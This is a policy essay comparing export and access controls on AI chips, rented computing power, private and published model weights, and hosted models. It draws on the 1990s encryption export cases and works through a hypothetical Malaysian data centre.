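The charge that Anthropic's ownership rule discriminates by nationality is partly right. The rule doesn't consider individuals' citizenship, so a Chinese citizen in London can use Claude at home, while a British colleague at a Chinese-owned company can't use it at work. But it treats a Chinese-owned restaurant chain in Malaysia the same way as a Chinese-owned arms manufacturer. When Anthropic examined 30 days of use linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A government can license harmless projects individually, but Anthropic's announcement offers no exceptions. Anthropic could reply that it can't inspect how a restaurant chain's parent company uses the account. That is true, but it also applies to many customers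 Anthropic accepts.

The lack of appeal is harder to defend. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend a trusted user "in its sole discretion", without a refund. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still being refused. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted the same person at once. This is one unverified complaint, and the applicant suspected a software fault, but an appeal would help a company discover such a fault.

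Developers need some discretion, because a full explanation of each refusal would show fraudsters what to avoid. They could still have a second person review each refusal and give legitimate organisations a general reason. ENISA could rely on the Commission to argue its case in San Francisco, but a hospital or small security firm abroad has no comparable way to challenge a decision.

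## Screening physical goods, copyable files and hosted services compared

A developer can cut off a hospital abroad that uses its hosted model, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the hospital only sends it questions. If the hospital had its own copy of the model, the developer could stop sending updates but couldn't switch it off. If the hospital had bought chips, it could also keep using them, but they would be at a physical address and the seller would know how many it had shipped.

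### Why chips are easier to control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full argument for governing AI through its hardware. The 19 authors came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. They point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's copy takes nothing away from anybody else's. Computing hardware is different in four ways:

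- **Detectability:** training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- **Excludability:** a seller or government can keep somebody from using a chip by not letting them have it.
- **Quantifiability:** officials can measure and verify computing power.
- **Concentration:** only a few companies design the chips, manufacture them, or build the machines that print their circuits.

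According to the paper, these properties let governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the resources for it, and enforce rules. The authors disagree among themselves about which policies would be wise.

Concentration has held up best since 2024, and the American rule of November 2026 relies on it. Quantifiability has worked at the factory but less well after goods leave it, as the huge range of estimates of smuggling into China shows.

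Large groups of chips are easier to detect than small ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a training cluster of 100,000 needs at least 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The 758 H100s that exceed the November threshold need about half a megawatt, or perhaps one megawatt with cooling. A large office building can use that much, so officials won't find a group that size by looking at electricity bills.

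Excludability is weaker than the paper's short definition suggests, because a company can rent the use of a chip that officials have kept out of its country.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability. Some specialised models could be dangerous even with little computing power. Controls also encourage buyers to smuggle chips or develop their own supply, as Beijing did when it left Nvidia's H200s waiting in Hong Kong. They also worry about privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power, and recommend excluding small-scale computing from controls.

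Chip controls are also less effective once a model has been trained, because anyone who obtains its weights can skip training, which uses more computing power than any other part of development. They still need chips to run the model, but a few servers may be enough for one copy. Chip controls can therefore make it hard to offer a stolen model to millions of customers, but they will do little to stop a small group of hackers from using it.

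Reddie ranks the difficulties differently. He writes that regulating physical goods is difficult, regulating software is harder, and regulating access to a capability hosted in the cloud "may be harder still". He is probably right that users of hosted services are harder to identify, since anyone could be typing, but their use is easier to stop. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours, which no customs service could do to a shipment of chips. Anthropic's difficulty was telling which users it had to cut off.

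### When encryption was a munition

The United States has tried to keep files from foreigners before. Encryption makes a message readable only to someone with the right key. American agencies intercept foreign communications, so the government did not want strong encryption to spread. Until 1996 the State Department controlled encryption software under the same regulations as weapons.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it wouldn't have removed the copies already abroad.

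The rules also treated the same text differently depending on the medium. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which could be exported freely, but a floppy disk with the same code needed a licence. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. The government had anticipated this and reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

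Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He had developed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper and as a program. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish either. After he sued, the department conceded that the paper was exempt.

Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added a one-way hash function, a common kind of program that turns data into a short code that is hard to reverse. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein designed Snuffle partly to show how easily a hash function could be turned into encryption.

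A federal district judge ruled for him twice in 1996, finding that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before publishing). That December, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which added its own rules to the EAR. The judge struck those down in 1997, but they stayed in force while the government appealed.

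In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (May 1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the district judge's decision by two votes to one. It found that the Commerce rules applied directly to scientific expression and gave officials "boundless discretion", because the only test was whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. The rules also lacked procedural safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but there was no deadline after a referral, and an applicant couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

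The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can operate a machine. The majority replied that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program translates it into object code. They added that if having any practical function stripped speech of its protection, the government could require licenses for spoken commands as soon as computers understood them.

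Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine and that most people who received it wanted to keep messages secret, not to discuss the code. He was very likely right about most users, but the government had produced no evidence against Bernstein's experts, who testified that cryptographers routinely use source code to explain their ideas to each other.

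### What remained after 2000

The appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district judge. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the case ended in 2003 with the rules in place.

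The best-known ruling on code as speech is therefore not a binding precedent, although a ruling in a similar case is. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had also sued for the right to publish encryption programs. He lost in the district court, but in 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, held that the First Amendment protects source code.

The government had been loosening the rules in stages. Encryption strength depends partly on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In December 1996 the Commerce Department let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop products that would let officials recover the keys. It had previously readily allowed exports with 40-bit keys, and there are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys. The department dropped the key-recovery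 condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single government review, and let programmers publish source code if they notified the government.

It isn't clear how much Bernstein contributed to this change. American software companies were also pressing for it, because they were losing sales to foreign rivals and internet commerce needed secure payments. The government's loss in front of the panel gave it another reason to act before a larger group of judges could rule.

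Some export controls on encryption remain. Companies export most encryption products under a licence exception called ENC. They classify ordinary products themselves and in many cases send BIS an annual report. They have to submit more sensitive ones, such as some network equipment, for review and wait 30 days. Some sales to foreign governments still need a licence. Since 2021 a programmer who publishes encryption source code has had to email BIS and the National Security Agency only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

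### What this means for model weights

A control on the weights of leading AI models has a better chance of working than the controls on encryption software such as PGP did, as long as the few companies that hold the weights keep them private. Encryption was hard to control partly because the ideas were public, so a competent programmer abroad could read a paper about an encryption method and write a program that used it. Nobody can work out a leading model's weights from a paper, because producing them takes a training run on thousands of chips.

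If the control fails, though, the failure is at least as complete. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte. An ordinary 10-gigabit connection can transfer that in less than 15 minutes, and the original stays in place, so the owner may not notice. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, whereas a chip smuggler has to steal or buy every chip.

The legal comparison between model weights and source code is also imperfect. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that people write source code for others to read. People don't write weights, and they can't understand what a model does by reading billions of them. In that respect weights are closer to object code, and the court expressly gave no opinion on object code. It also said that much software is surely not expressive.

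Still, the majority valued source code partly because other scientists could compile it and test the author's claims. Researchers use published weights similarly, to check how a model behaves and try to work out why. A court could accept that publishing weights is part of scientific discussion even though nobody reads them. The encryption rulings apply more directly to the code that defines a model's architecture, because it is ordinary source code.

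Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The faults that the appeals court found in the encryption rules suggest that these protections would be specific criteria, a deadline for each decision and a prompt hearing in court. They would also help a developer if a court ruled that weights are not speech. A licensing system for weights would probably fail today for lack of specific criteria, because the government has no published standard for restricting a model.

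### Openly published weights

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule did not control published model weights. Its control on private weights also had two exclusions that depended on published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

The first exemption covered any private model less powerful than the most powerful published one, measured by the number of operations used in training. If somebody published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could export a private model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ without a licence, although that is three times the rule's threshold of 10²⁶. Any developer, including a Chinese one, could thus remove private American models from control by publishing a model trained with more operations.

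The exclusion makes sense because guarding a file does little good if people can download a better one. But the number of training operations is an imperfect measure of a model's ability. A newer private model may do more than an older published one that took more operations to train, and the exclusion would still have exempted it from control.

The second exclusion covered private models that a company made by training a published one further, using up to 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher. For the published model in the example, the limit would be 4 × 10²⁵. A company could take the published weights, spend heavily on making them better at finding software flaws, keep the result secret and export it without a licence.

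The rule also covered models made abroad with controlled American chips. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) notes that a Chinese company would have needed an American licence to transfer such a model to another Chinese company inside China, but not to publish the weights for anyone to download.

BIS could have done little about a model that was already public. It could in principle require a licence before publication, because the exemption for published software is only a regulation, and in the 1990s the government withheld it from encryption software. But Bernstein challenged that kind of licence requirement, and an American rule couldn't stop a developer in Hangzhou from publishing a model. The US government could punish the developer afterwards by cutting off its supply of chips, though the model would remain available.

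Once a model's weights are public, a government can still screen the buyers of chips and the large data centres that run models for others, and prosecute people who use a model to commit crimes. However, it can't choose who has the model. That is a serious drawback if the model can help carry out attacks, but it also means no government can cut off a foreign hospital that depends on it.

### Five objects compared

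The table separates rented computing power from the chips themselves, and private weights from published ones, because the remedies differ.

| Object | Moment of screening | Criterion | Proof | If the use changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Before each export, reexport or transfer | Performance, destination, owner and use | Shipping records, laboratory tests, inspections | The holder may need a new licence | Refuse more chips or prosecute; the chip still works |
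| Rented computing power | When an operator assigns chips to a customer | Customer's headquarters and amount of power | The operator's customer records | The operator needs a licence above the threshold | End the rental; the customer keeps what it trained |
| Private weights | Before the first copy leaves | Recipient and its security | Contracts and audits, which can't rule out a hidden copy | The holder can change it unseen | Sue or prosecute; no sure recall |
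| Published weights | Only before publication | What the model can do | Tests of the model | Nobody has to ask | None for the file |
| Hosted model | At sign-up and during use | Who the user is and what she asks | Identity documents and usage records | The provider may notice and check again | Close the account; the user keeps the answers |

Governments screening chip sales rely mostly on evidence gathered before export. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on sales to China, for example, requires nearly all of it before the chips leave. For a hosted model, the best evidence comes after users have access, when the provider can see thousands of accounts asking similar questions.

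Land and mineral deposits, as in the Cheyenne and Canadian lithium cases, are physical like chips but cannot be moved. Distillation can make a hosted model more like a copyable file, because by the time the provider closes the rival's accounts, the rival has already collected the model's answers.

### A hard case: weights in a foreign data centre

Suppose an American developer wants to serve Malaysian banks and hospitals from within Malaysia. It sends a copy of its private weights to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur that a Malaysian company owns and equips with 1,000 H100s. The customers type questions and receive answers, but never see the weights.

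The customers are using a hosted model, the Malaysian operator has a file on its own machines, and the company that sold the servers has shipped chips. Three rows of the table apply at once, and American law treats them very differently.

The chips need a licence under the November rule because the Malaysian company has no American parent. The weights probably don't, because the control list no longer has an entry for them, so BIS could step in only through its rules on particular users and uses, or by sending the developer a letter. In 2025 officials would have presumed denial for Malaysia unless an exception applied, but *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, lists 18 foreign destinations with a presumption of approval, including Japan and Norway.

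Suppose one customer is a factory in Penang whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The 1,000 chips together have a TPP of about 15.8 million, which is above the November threshold. The factory's questions use only a tiny part of that capacity, but no customer has a fixed set of chips, so any question might run on any of them. The developer could reasonably say that the factory uses a few seconds of one server a day, while a strict official could say that it has access to the whole system.

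The wording on models makes this harder, because WilmerHale reads the rule as also covering a data centre whose permitted customer provides AI models to a restricted company. In Kuala Lumpur the American developer is the data centre's permitted customer, and the factory uses its model. The developer might be "providing" that model if the word includes answering the factory's questions, but not if it means handing over the weights. The second reading seems better, because the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, and a factory asking for help with invoices isn't doing that. A cautious operator would still want BIS to confirm it.

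The difference between the rows is clearest when the use changes. If the Malaysian operator decided to rent all 1,000 chips to a Chinese developer, it would have to get a licence first, although no chip would move. If it instead copied the American weights and sent them to the same developer, it would probably break its contract, but it would not need a licence unless the recipient was on a restricted list or another special rule applied. The American rules are now stricter about the chips than about the model that runs on them, though the operator could send the model abroad in minutes.

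Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a warning sign that BIS added in January 2025 to address a similar problem with American cloud providers. It concerned a provider that trains an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then transfers the weights to that customer. Officials can see the data centre in the United States where the training happens, but they may lose track of the model when the customer receives the file.

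The developer could reduce the risk in Kuala Lumpur by keeping the weights encrypted except inside the processors and holding the key in the United States. The machines would need the key each time they started, and the developer could refuse to provide it. The operator would then own the hardware but have no usable copy of the model. The operator might still get around this protection, because it has physical control of the machines and plenty of time to look for a weakness. The arrangement also raises a legal question, because the EAR's exemption for encrypted storage abroad was not written for a foreign machine that decrypts a model to run it.

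Who holds the key would also affect what happens in an emergency. If Washington ordered the developer to stop serving foreigners, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, a developer that held the key could shut down the Malaysian service almost as fast as one in Virginia. If the operator had an unencrypted copy, the banks and hospitals could keep using the service, and the developer could only sue. The June order gives a Malaysian hospital good reason to want the operator to have that copy, but this arrangement also gives Washington the most reason to worry.
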